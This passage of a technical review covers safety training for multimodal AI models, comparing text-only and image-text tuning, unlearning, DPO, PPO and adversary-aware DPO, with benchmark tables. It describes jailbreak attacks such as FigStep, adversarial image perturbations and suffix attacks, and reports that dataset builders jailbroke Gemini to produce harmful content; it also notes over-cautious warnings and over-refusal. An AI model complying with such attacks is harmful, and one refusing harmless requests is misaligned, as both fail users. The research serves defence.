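| DPO, image-text | 96.60 | 99.91 | 27.01 |
| PPO, image-text | 96.40 | 99.73 | 35.47 |

On the leaky tests, textual SFT was within three points of image-text SFT on the FigStep questions and ahead of it on VLSafe. On VLSBench, it scored only 7 points above the untuned model. The two DPO rows give the cleanest comparison, because the textual version used the same kind of preference data with the images removed. Removing them lowered scores by at most 6 points on the leaky tests, but cut the safety rate on VLSBench from 27.01% to 13.99%. Training with images therefore improves safety in ways that leaky tests barely measure, but it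 isn't enough, since even the best of these models responded unsafely to nearly two-thirds of the pairs.

The results for Qwen2-VL-7B are more favorable to text-only training. Textual SFT raised its VLSBench score from 13.77% to 67.42%, more than four-fifths of the gain from image-text SFT, which reached 78.39%. Perhaps a model that understands images better can apply refusals learned from text to image inputs.

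It is also possible that tuning simply made Qwen2-VL-7B more cautious. Most of its safe responses were warnings, and VLSBench has no harmless pairs, so it doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings. The same doubt applies to an experiment in which Hu and colleagues added a safety instruction to the input. On a subset of 500 pairs, the instruction raised the untuned LLaVA-7B's score from 6.6% to 44.5%, well above any trained version. Either LLaVA can recognize many dangers that it normally ignores, or it gives warnings more freely when told to be careful. Contrastive pairs, which combine the same text with a harmless image and a harmful one, can distinguish between these explanations.

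Hu and colleagues also tried the unlearning loss of Chakraborty and colleagues, with the same three weights. It scored above 95% on the leaky tests but destroyed much of LLaVA-7B's general ability. The model repeated itself so badly that it scored zero on two general benchmarks, MME and MM-Vet. That is the kind of failure one would expect from a loss term with no lower limit, although Chakraborty and colleagues saw no such collapse in their own runs. A variant called Safe Unlearning replaces the unbounded term with

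$$-\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^{\text{harm}} \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{harm}} \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability. This term approaches zero as the harmful answer becomes unlikely, so there is little left to gain from pushing further. The variant preserved most of LLaVA-7B's general ability, but its VLSBench score was only 11.72%.

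### Does leakage explain the VLGuard result?

Leakage explains much of the apparent success of text-only training. One of the tests that Chakraborty and colleagues used came from JailbreakV, which is among the leaky datasets. But leakage doesn't explain why text-only training failed in the VLGuard study. A model that had learned to refuse harmful text should refuse most unsafe instructions about safe images, yet LLaVA-7B answered 85.13% of them after text-only training.

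Chakraborty and colleagues would attribute the failure to SFT. They suggest that SFT forces the model toward a fixed refusal that may be far from its usual output, so the model memorizes the training prompts and generalizes poorly. Unlearning instead lowers the probability of harmful answers, which they think steers the model away from harm more broadly. Their evidence is that unlearning beat SFT when both used the same FigStep data.

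That comparison is weaker than it looks. Their SFT model still answered 30.76% of FigStep attacks after training on FigStep, whereas all of the VLGuard-tuned models answered 2% or less without training on any. A model that doesn't reliably refuse its training prompts can hardly have memorized them, and the SFT baseline may have been undertrained. When Hu and colleagues applied SFT and both forms of unlearning to text from the same source, all three scored above 90% on the leaky tests. Safe Unlearning and SFT also scored about equally badly on VLSBench. The training method alone seems unlikely to explain a failure as large as the one in the VLGuard study.

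The mix of training data may explain more. In Zong and colleagues' text-only run, no safety example had an image, but nearly all of the ordinary LLaVA samples did. A model could lower its loss on this mix by learning to refuse harmful requests only when there was no image. The other two groups' text-only runs used ordinary data without images, so the model had no such shortcut. In those runs, refusals did carry over to requests with images. None of the three groups changed only the ordinary data, so this remains a hypothesis.

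The content of the requests probably mattered too. VLGuard's unsafe instructions include requests for personal details about people in a photograph, which general text datasets may not cover. The studies also scored answers differently. Zong and colleagues' phrase matching gave the untuned LLaVA-7B a FigStep rate of 90.4%, while the volunteers in Chakraborty and colleagues' study judged only 53.84% of its answers harmful. This difference in scoring explains some of the gap between 87.0% and 5.7%, but not all of it.

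Leakage doesn't explain all of the success of textual unlearning. The usual FigStep prompt asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list, and the harmful words appear only in the image. Jailbreak in Pieces uses similarly generic text. Textual unlearning cut the success rates of both attacks to below 8%, so in these cases it affected how the model responded to images. Both attacks show the model something plainly harmful, such as a written request for fake passports or a picture of a bomb. VLSBench is harder because it includes many pairs where both the image and the text look innocent.

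### Do models respond to pictures or to words in pictures?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the separate effects of text and images on refusal. They tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. They added no safety tuning, so the results reflect the developers' training.

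The test combines 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions and three types of query, for about 11,300 requests per model. The image can be absent, blank, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, or the harmful request written in one of three styles. The query can be the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown in the image.

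When the text contained the harmful request, the image made little difference. On average, the ten models refused 93% of these requests with no image and 91% with a harmful picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception. Its refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when a harmful picture was added.

When the instruction was neutral and the danger was only in the image, the models refused an average of 65% of harmful pictures and 88% of harmful requests written out as images. Every model refused the written requests more often. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rates were 57.8% and 89.2%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends much more on how much harmful text a model can read from the image than on harmful visual content.

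Although the models treated pictures and words differently, four of the ten still refused about 89% or more of the harmful pictures. Pictures are less precise than sentences, so a model may comply because it has understood the activity differently. When a harmful picture came with an unrelated harmless question, the models refused only 18% of the time on average, but this isn't a safety failure because there was nothing harmful to refuse in the question. Li and colleagues chose intents that models usually refuse in text, so the difference between pictures and words may be smaller for requests that models refuse less reliably in text.

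They then looked for "safety neurons", individual units in the language model whose activity causes refusals. To test a unit, they replaced its activity with its average on harmless requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. They found between 48 and 130 such units per model for text, but no more than 9 for images. Disabling the text units cut refusals of directly harmful requests by an average of 43 points, and refusals of harmful pictures under the neutral instruction by about 20 points. Disabling the image units had no consistent effect on either.

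The models therefore refuse harmful pictures partly through the same units they use to refuse harmful text, which may be why text-only training transfers to images. But about two-thirds of the picture refusals survived without those units. Li and colleagues think the remaining visual safety signal is spread over many units, and that improving it will probably require training that acts directly on the model's visual representations. They didn't train a model to test this. Their search also covered only the language model, so a more compact mechanism could exist in the image encoder or the projector.

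### Audio and combined inputs

Text-only training would be even more useful for models that take audio and video, because harmful examples in those formats are scarcer still. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu et al., 2026) tested how well it carries over to such inputs. The benchmark has 23,328 tests, made by converting 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including written text, images, video, speech and combinations of these. Its attack success rate counts only inputs that the model understood, because a model that couldn't make out a noisy recording would otherwise look safe.

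MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that takes text, images and audio, was tuned separately on two text-only datasets and two image-text datasets. The table shows attack success rates for four kinds of input. The images contain written text, and the audio is synthetic speech.

| Training of MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Text | Image + text | Audio + text | Image + audio + text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.62 | 62.32 | 49.75 | 61.30 |
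| HH-Harmless, DPO (text-only) | 5.72 | 40.48 | 26.82 | 40.14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO (text-only) | 7.79 | 50.44 | 36.49 | 51.79 |
| VLGuard, SFT (image-text) | 5.62 | 13.56 | 16.87 | 25.20 |
| SPA-VL, DPO (image-text) | 5.74 | 15.59 | 16.94 | 20.12 |

Text-only training helped with every kind of input, so refusals learned from text do carry over to images and speech. But models with nearly the same attack success rate on text could differ widely on other inputs. HH-Harmless and VLGuard both brought the rate on text below 6%, yet the model trained on HH-Harmless answered three times as many harmful image requests as the one trained on VLGuard. Half of the image attacks still succeeded after DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Chakraborty and colleagues had used for unlearning. The models and tests differ too much to tell whether the change from unlearning to DPO caused this.

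VLGuard and SPA-VL contain no audio, yet they improved safety on spoken requests more than the text-only datasets did. One possible reason is that image-text training teaches a model to refuse even when part of the request arrives in another form. Scores on OmniBench, a test of general ability, fell by at most about 2 points in any run. Pan and colleagues' comparison didn't include over-refusal, which the earlier VLGuard results suggest could be large.

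They also tested three methods that leave the weights unchanged. The most effective of these on images, ECSO, checks the model's output for harm and prompts the model for a safer response if it finds any. It reduced the success rate to 33.46% on images with text and 34.23% on image, audio and text together. This was better than either text-only dataset on both kinds of input, though worse than either image-text dataset.

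To supply the missing formats, Pan and colleagues converted existing safety data, HH-Harmless and VLGuard, into text, image-text, audio-text and image-audio-text versions, and trained a separate copy of MiniCPM-o-2.6 on each. Training in the same format as the test was only slightly better than training on the original data. If format were the main obstacle for text-only data, converting HH-Harmless into images should have helped much more. VLGuard's advantage may therefore depend as much on which requests it contains as on the images that accompany them. The converted data closed the smallest share of the safety gap when the request combined image, audio and text.

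## How do models learn safety from preference data?

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The 2024 dataset SPA-VL contains about 100,000 such comparisons for requests with images. Before training, LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44% of the dataset's harmful test questions. After direct preference optimization (DPO) on 30,000 comparisons, it gave none, and its average on eight general benchmarks fell by two points. Ordinary DPO is weaker against attackers who use a model's weights to compute changes to an image. Adversary-aware DPO, a variant, stopped nearly all such attacks in one study, but the model's answers to open-ended questions got worse.

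### What does a preference pair add to a single answer?

SFT gives the model only one answer per request. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a stranger and asks where she lives. Training on a refusal raises the probability of that refusal, but the loss does not distinguish between a polite offer to describe the photograph and a guess at the woman's address, because neither is the given answer.

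In a preference pair, one of two answers to the same prompt is marked as worse. If a user asks where a photo was taken, the chosen answer might decline and offer to describe the scene, while the rejected answer reads a street sign in the background and guesses an address. Training on the pair teaches the model which difference between the two answers matters. A pair can also compare two safe answers when one is more useful, so the same dataset can cover both harmlessness and helpfulness.

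Comparisons are also often easier to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer.

### The reward-model route

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It first trains a separate reward model $r_\psi$, which gives a score to any answer $y$ to a request $x$. (For a multimodal model, $x$ includes the image.) The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring the chosen answer $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

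$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r_\psi(x, y_w) - r_\psi(x, y_l)\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible.

The multimodal model $\pi_\theta$ then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\psi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right).$$

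Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly because its training data contained nothing like them.

PPO is the usual algorithm for this step. It also limits the size of each update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token after an update divided by its probability before, and let $\hat{A}_t$ estimate how much better than expected that token turned out to be. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) proposes maximising the average of

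$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good token's probability once it has risen by 20%, so a single sample that scores well by chance can't change the model much. PPO takes a lot of compute and memory because training involves the model itself, the reference model, the reward model and usually a critic, a network that estimates the expected reward.

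### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above has the reference model's probabilities, reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

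$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute, but it depends only on the request. It therefore cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities that the two models give to the answers. Let

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

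measure how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The loss for one preference pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\right]\right),$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\beta$ controls how closely the first stays to the second.

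For one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the two models are identical at the start, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2, making it about 7 times as likely, and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, making it about one-twentieth as likely. The term inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

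The update shrinks as the model orders the pair better, because the gradient carries a weight equal to $\sigma$ applied to the rejected answer's implied reward minus the chosen answer's. In the example, this weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38. For a pair that the model orders wrongly by the same margin, it would be 0.62. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. The unbounded unlearning term that Chakraborty and colleagues used does not shrink its updates in this way.

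The loss also has a weakness in that it depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected answer's by 7, the loss would still be 0.474, even though both answers had become less likely and some other answer more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and find that it can undo safety training in text-only models. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

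The damage came from preference pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations in the model. In a small example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented the damage and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. A safety preference dataset therefore needs pairs whose answers are clearly different.

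### Building SPA-VL

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a preference dataset for image requests, built almost entirely by machine. Each of its 100,788 samples has a question, an image, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The training set has 93,258 samples and the validation set has 7,000. Two test sets of 265 samples each, HarmEval and HelpEval, measure harmlessness and helpfulness.

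The images come from LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images. Zhang and colleagues divided harm into 53 subcategories and searched the collection with six keywords for each. They discarded images containing more than five words and checked the rest by hand for explicit material. Because of the word limit, the dataset has few text-heavy images like those used in FigStep attacks.

Google's Gemini 1.0 models then wrote a caption and three requests for each picture. The easy question usually begins with "what" or "how" and relates closely to the image. The other two requests, a hard question and a hard statement, are more elaborate versions of it. The researchers used a jailbreak prompt to get these two because Gemini tends to avoid writing harmful content. A classifier called MD-Judge rated nearly half of the resulting questions as unsafe.

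The answers come from 12 sources: ten open multimodal models, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, and the same Gemini under a jailbreak prompt. MD-Judge rated 49% of the jailbroken Gemini's answers as unsafe, compared with 4% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Zhang and colleagues sorted the sources into five groups by the share of their answers rated unsafe, and drew the two answers for each question from different groups.

GPT-4V chose the better answer in each pair, considering harmlessness and helpfulness together. Because model judges can favor whichever answer comes first, the researchers asked twice with the order swapped and kept a pair only if the two choices matched. They discarded ties and used Gemini when GPT-4V refused to judge harmful material. Human annotators agreed with the automated choice on 94% to 98% of a sample of pairs, depending on the type of question.

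Because the preference judgment combines safety and usefulness, a pair doesn't record whether an answer was chosen for being safer or more useful. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness on text. In *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a newer image-text dataset with 53,101 pairs, a combined score again determines the chosen answer.

### What can a model learn from a merely better answer?

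Some of the chosen answers in SPA-VL are unsafe. MD-Judge flagged 11.7% of them as unsafe, compared with 42.23% of the rejected ones. For requests about manipulating people, the rate among chosen answers reached 17.89%. SFT on the chosen answers alone would thus train a model to copy an unsafe answer in about one example in nine.

These two rates also imply that between 31% and 42% of the pairs give a clear safety signal, with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. In at least 46%, the classifier labeled both answers safe, so the preference mostly reflects helpfulness or style. The rest, at most 12%, have an unsafe chosen answer.

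A model trained with DPO can still learn something from a pair of harmful answers. If the chosen answer gives vague advice on committing fraud and the rejected one gives a working plan, the update shifts probability away from the plan and makes the vague advice more likely relative to it. But the pair doesn't show that a refusal would have been better than both, so the model has to learn that from other pairs. Preference data works as a whole only if the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones on average. The gap between 11.7% and 42.23% suggests that they are in SPA-VL.

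Chosen and rejected answers can also differ in ways unrelated to safety, and a model can learn those differences as well. In SPA-VL, chosen answers are about a fifth longer than rejected ones, so a model could lower its loss partly by writing longer answers.

### Results on harm and helpfulness

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B with DPO and with PPO on samples of different sizes. They froze the image encoder and updated the projector and language model for one epoch. The first four numeric columns show the percentage of unsafe responses or successful attacks, so lower is safer. The last two show helpfulness scores, where higher is better.

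| Training of LLaVA-7B | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | HarmEval | Anthropic-Helpful | HelpEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.54 | 98.08 | 99.81 | 44.15 | – | – |
| DPO, 1,000 pairs | 18.75 | 91.54 | 96.73 | 26.04 | 58.5 | 35.65 |
| DPO, 5,000 | 4.46 | 10.00 | 40.00 | 1.89 | 64.0 | 42.86 |
| DPO, 10,000 | 2.53 | 5.77 | 6.54 | 0.38 | 63.0 | 40.85 |
| DPO, 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69.5 | 45.72 |
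| DPO, 90,000 | 1.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 70.0 | 50.63 |
| PPO, 1,000 pairs | 18.75 | 97.31 | 98.46 | 41.89 | 58.0 | 28.61 |
| PPO, 5,000 | 10.27 | 36.15 | 85.77 | 10.19 | 61.0 | 48.54 |
| PPO, 10,000 | 4.32 | 8.65 | 17.50 | 0.00 | 64.5 | 67.60 |
| PPO, 30,000 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 3.27 | 0.00 | 65.5 | 52.09 |
| PPO, 90,000 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 70.0 | 71.04 |

With 30,000 pairs or more, both methods nearly eliminated unsafe answers on all of these tests. On MM-SafetyBench's images of written phrases, DPO reduced the attack success rate from 22.62% to 0.60%, even though the training data had few pictures with much text. DPO on SPA-VL also lowered the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench for two other open models, from 14.29% to 1.64% for Qwen-VL-Chat and from 16.22% to 1.04% for InternLM-XComposer.

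The AdvBench figures for the untuned model look doubtful. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-7B answered 6.45% of plain AdvBench requests, but Zhang and colleagues report 98.08% for the same model. Scoring is unlikely to explain the gap, because Zong and colleagues used phrase matching, which tends to give higher rates than a judge. The two groups may have formatted their prompts differently. The 98-point drop probably reflects the test setup as much as the training.

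Anthropic-Helpful has 100 ordinary text requests. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to these requests with a baseline's. HelpEval has image requests that mostly involve following instructions or giving an opinion. Its score is the share of cases in which the trained model's answer beat GPT-4V's, counting only cases where both answers were safe. By this measure, the final PPO model was more helpful than GPT-4V, winning 71% of the time.

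There are three reasons to be cautious about that result. The trained models learned from GPT-4V's preferences, so a judge from the same family may favor them, although human annotators agreed with its judgments. The PPO score fell from 67.60% to 52.09% before rising to 71.04%, which suggests that it varies considerably between runs. Neither helpfulness test targets harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

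The benefits also depend on the starting model and on what the preference pairs contain. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), a DPO baseline raised a 4-billion-parameter model's safety score on MM-SafetyBench by only 3.9 points, to 61.1, but the share of its SIUO answers that were both safe and effective fell by 3.5 points, to 37.2%.

### Results on general benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability did not decline significantly. The changes were small on most tests, but larger for DPO than for PPO.

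| Benchmark | Untuned LLaVA-7B | DPO, 30,000 pairs | DPO, 90,000 | PPO, 30,000 | PPO, 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 85.85 | 78.59 | 80.28 | 82.81 | 82.14 |
| VQAv2 | 76.65 | 74.38 | 75.22 | 76.32 | 75.92 |
| GQA | 61.99 | 58.02 | 58.64 | 60.95 | 60.65 |
| VizWiz | 53.97 | 56.99 | 57.69 | 58.08 | 57.31 |
| ScienceQA | 70.43 | 69.32 | 68.99 | 69.70 | 68.47 |
| TextVQA | 46.07 | 43.07 | 43.64 | 44.45 | 44.64 |
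| SEED-Bench | 60.52 | 60.58 | 60.81 | 60.63 | 60.30 |
| MMBench | 64.78 | 63.40 | 64.52 | 64.43 | 63.92 |

The average over all eight benchmarks fell from 65.0 to 63.0 for DPO with 30,000 pairs and to 64.7 for PPO with the same data. The largest loss was the DPO model's 7-point drop on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. A 3-point gain on VizWiz partly offset this loss in the average.

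Zhang and colleagues suspect that PPO's explicit reward helps it balance helpfulness against safety. The results on general benchmarks may have a simpler explanation, which is that PPO's learning rate was half of DPO's, and smaller updates usually disturb other abilities less. The team chose its settings to validate the dataset, not to get the best from each method, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. The later section on costs compares preference training on SPA-VL with SFT on the same base model.

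LoRA worked less well here than it had with VLGuard. After DPO with LoRA on 30,000 pairs, LLaVA-7B refused every AdvBench request but still gave unsafe answers to 14.01% of HarmEval questions. After full training, it gave none. The LoRA run used batches eight times as large, so it made an eighth as many updates, which may account for some of the difference.

### How much data, and from which models?

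The first table seems to show that a model needs between 5,000 and 30,000 preference pairs to become reliably safe. A few thousand VLGuard samples had been enough for SFT to stop FigStep attacks. But every SPA-VL run went through its data only once, in batches of 8, so the run with 1,000 pairs made only about 125 small updates. The results don't show whether the smaller sets lacked variety or training stopped too early. Beyond 30,000 pairs, more data brought no clear gain in safety. DPO's rate on MM-SafetyBench rose from 0.60% to 1.49%, a difference of about six answers.

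Zhang and colleagues also varied the source of the answers and the type of question, each time using DPO on about 10,000 pairs.

| Training pairs | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | MM-SafetyBench | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the 3 safest models | 32.50 | 65.38 | 9.67 | 13.97 |
| Answers from 5 relatively safe models | 14.81 | 35.00 | 6.55 | 4.53 |
| Answers from the 5 least safe models | 9.04 | 60.77 | 6.70 | 7.17 |
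| Easy questions only | 3.85 | 24.04 | 3.72 | 2.26 |
| Hard questions only | 2.12 | 11.54 | 3.87 | 0.75 |
| Hard statements only | 2.12 | 5.00 | 3.87 | 8.70 |
| All 12 sources and all question types | 0.58 | 6.54 | 2.53 | 0.38 or 6.11 |

Preference pairs built only from the safest models' answers produced the least safe result on all four tests. This makes sense because the method learns from the differences between answers, and when both are usually safe, the pairs contain little information about what to avoid. Pairs from the least safe models, on the other hand, offer few good answers to prefer.

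In the comparison of question types, the mixture did best on plain AdvBench requests and MM-SafetyBench. Training on hard statements gave slightly more protection against the suffix attack but the worst HarmEval result of any question type. Zhang and colleagues report two HarmEval rates for the full mixture, 0.38% and 6.11%. At the higher rate, the mixture would no longer beat the relatively safe models on that test. They also report two rates for the mixture on plain AdvBench requests, 0.58% in this comparison and 5.77% in the comparison of data sizes.

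Zhang and colleagues conclude that diverse answers are critical, but in a study of text-only models, attacks succeeded more often when the training data included other models' answers. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts and changed only where the answers came from. When each model wrote both answers itself and a reward model ranked them, an average of 14% of AdvBench attacks succeeded. Drawing the answers from a pool of 11 models raised this to 22%. Using GPT-4o's answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected raised it to 54%.

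Their explanation is that the model learns to recognize which model wrote an answer. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. The model could therefore succeed in training by imitating a style, without learning much about safety. Matching the two answers for length, format or relevance didn't solve the problem, so the features that distinguish them must be subtler.

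However, the case against diverse answers is weaker than it appears from those averages, which count only responses that GPT-4o gave the worst of five harm ratings. When Wang and colleagues instead searched for refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models did better than self-written answers. On average, 36% of attacks succeeded with the pool, compared with 54% with self-written answers.

SPA-VL also avoids the worst of these designs, because any of its 12 sources can supply either the chosen or the rejected answer. The safer sources' answers will still be chosen more often, so a model could learn some of their style. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their mixture with pairs written by LLaVA alone, so it is unclear whether a multimodal model learns safety better from other models' answers or its own.

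### Adversary-aware DPO

The preference pairs in SPA-VL use ordinary images. Attackers can also use a model's weights to alter images, and VLGuard tuning had given little protection against this. In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that DPO on ordinary images protected better than VLGuard tuning, but not well enough, and they added such alterations to the training.

The method follows the usual pattern of adversarial training. For each harmful request, it searches within a fixed limit for the change to the image, $\delta^*$, that makes the rejected answer most likely. It then updates the model to give the preferred answer despite that change, and repeats. Training uses this worst-case perturbation in two places.

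The first is the reference model. Before DPO begins, Weng and colleagues train a model $f$ to minimise

$$-\log f(Y_p \mid x_I + \delta^*, x_T) - \alpha \log f(Y_{\text{util}} \mid x_I^{\text{util}}, x_T^{\text{util}}),$$

where $x_I$ and $x_T$ are the image and text of a harmful request and $Y_p$ is the preferred safe answer. The second term is ordinary SFT on harmless examples, with a weight $\alpha$, to preserve general ability. The result, $f_{\text{AT}}$, replaces the ordinary reference model. DPO usually starts from a copy of its reference model, in which case the tuned model begins with this resistance already built in.

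The perturbation also enters the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_p \mid x_I + \delta^*, x_T)}{f_{\text{AT}}(Y_p \mid x_I, x_T)} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_r \mid x_I + \delta^*, x_T)}{f_{\text{AT}}(Y_r \mid x_I, x_T)}\right),$$

where $Y_r$ is the rejected answer. The model in training, $f_\theta$, receives the perturbed image, while the reference model receives the clean one. To lower the loss, the trained model must therefore favor the safe answer under attack more strongly than the reference model does without one.

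Weng and colleagues used 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary LLaVA samples to train LoRA adapters on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5. The first four numeric columns are attack success rates. The universal perturbation is one image pattern used for all requests, while the individual perturbation is computed separately for each request. The last two columns are scores on open-ended questions about images, where higher is better.

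| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Universal perturbation | Individual perturbation | Image-text jailbreaks | Text jailbreaks with an image | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 84.0 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| SFT | 19.0 | 76.0 | 10.3 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 12.0 | 33.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| DPO, adversarial reference only | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 47.7 |
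| DPO, adversarial loss only | 7.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| Adversary-aware DPO (both) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 | 48.2 |

SFT barely helped against individual perturbations, which still succeeded in 76% of cases. DPO reduced this to 33%, and adversary-aware DPO to 0.5%. Adversary-aware DPO also did better on jailbreaks that involve no computed perturbation, so the model learned more than resistance to one kind of perturbation.

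Most of the gain came from the adversarially trained reference model. Adding the adversarial loss changed the results little on LLaVA-1.5, and on LLaVA-1.6 the success rate of text jailbreaks rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. Weng and colleagues did not report how safe the reference model was before DPO. Ordinary DPO started from a model with no safety tuning, so the adversarial version had an extra stage of training on safe answers. Some of its advantage may come from that stage rather than from the perturbations.

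Adversary-aware DPO produced worse answers to open-ended questions than ordinary DPO. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 28.9 to 24.2 and its LLaVA-Bench score from 54.4 to 48.2. On LLaVA-1.6, the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 59.1 to 50.9, and the number of correct answers on a 1,000-question test of reading text in images fell from 489 to 433. Accuracy on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, hardly changed for either model, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the decline. Weng and colleagues think the model became more conservative and sometimes mishandled harmless requests.

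Using only the adversarial loss kept the MM-Vet score at 28.9 and still reduced the success of individual perturbations to 8.5%, which may be a better compromise for some uses. Another option is to perturb the language model's internal activations instead of the image. LLaVA-1.6 trained with this version of the full method scored 42.6 on MM-Vet, close to the untuned model's 43.1, but individual perturbations succeeded in 10.5% of cases. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* also describes a method that combines adversarial training with DPO to update the image encoder.

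All of these success rates come from tests on two related 7B models. Weng and colleagues used only one search method to find perturbations during training and left others to future work, so an attacker who used a different method might succeed more often.

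## Can helpfulness and harmlessness be trained as separate goals?

Developers can train helpfulness and harmlessness as separate goals by collecting separate labels for each, training a scoring model on each set of labels, and then making the multimodal model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. Safe RLHF-V, the main method of this kind for image requests, made three open models both safer and more helpful, as judged by GPT-4o, although training on safety labels alone often made them safer still. In a 2026 study, adding such a limit to GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, brought no benefit at first because the algorithm cancelled the penalty for harm. After two fixes, 4.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without a limit.

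### Why one preference label mixes two judgments

A single preference label, like those in SPA-VL, combines safety and usefulness. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a padlock and asks how to open it without the key. One answer explains how to pick the lock, and the other only refuses. The explanation is more useful and the refusal is safer, so an annotator who can give only one label has to decide how much each quality matters, and another annotator may decide differently. The dataset then contains a trade-off that nobody chose explicitly, and a developer who wants a stricter model has to relabel the pairs.

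With two labels, the annotator marks the explanation as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful. The developer decides during training how to balance the two. Some evidence from text data suggests that the labels measure different things. *BeaverTails* (2023) found no significant correlation between the scores of a reward model trained on helpfulness and whether an answer was safe.

### BeaverTails-V

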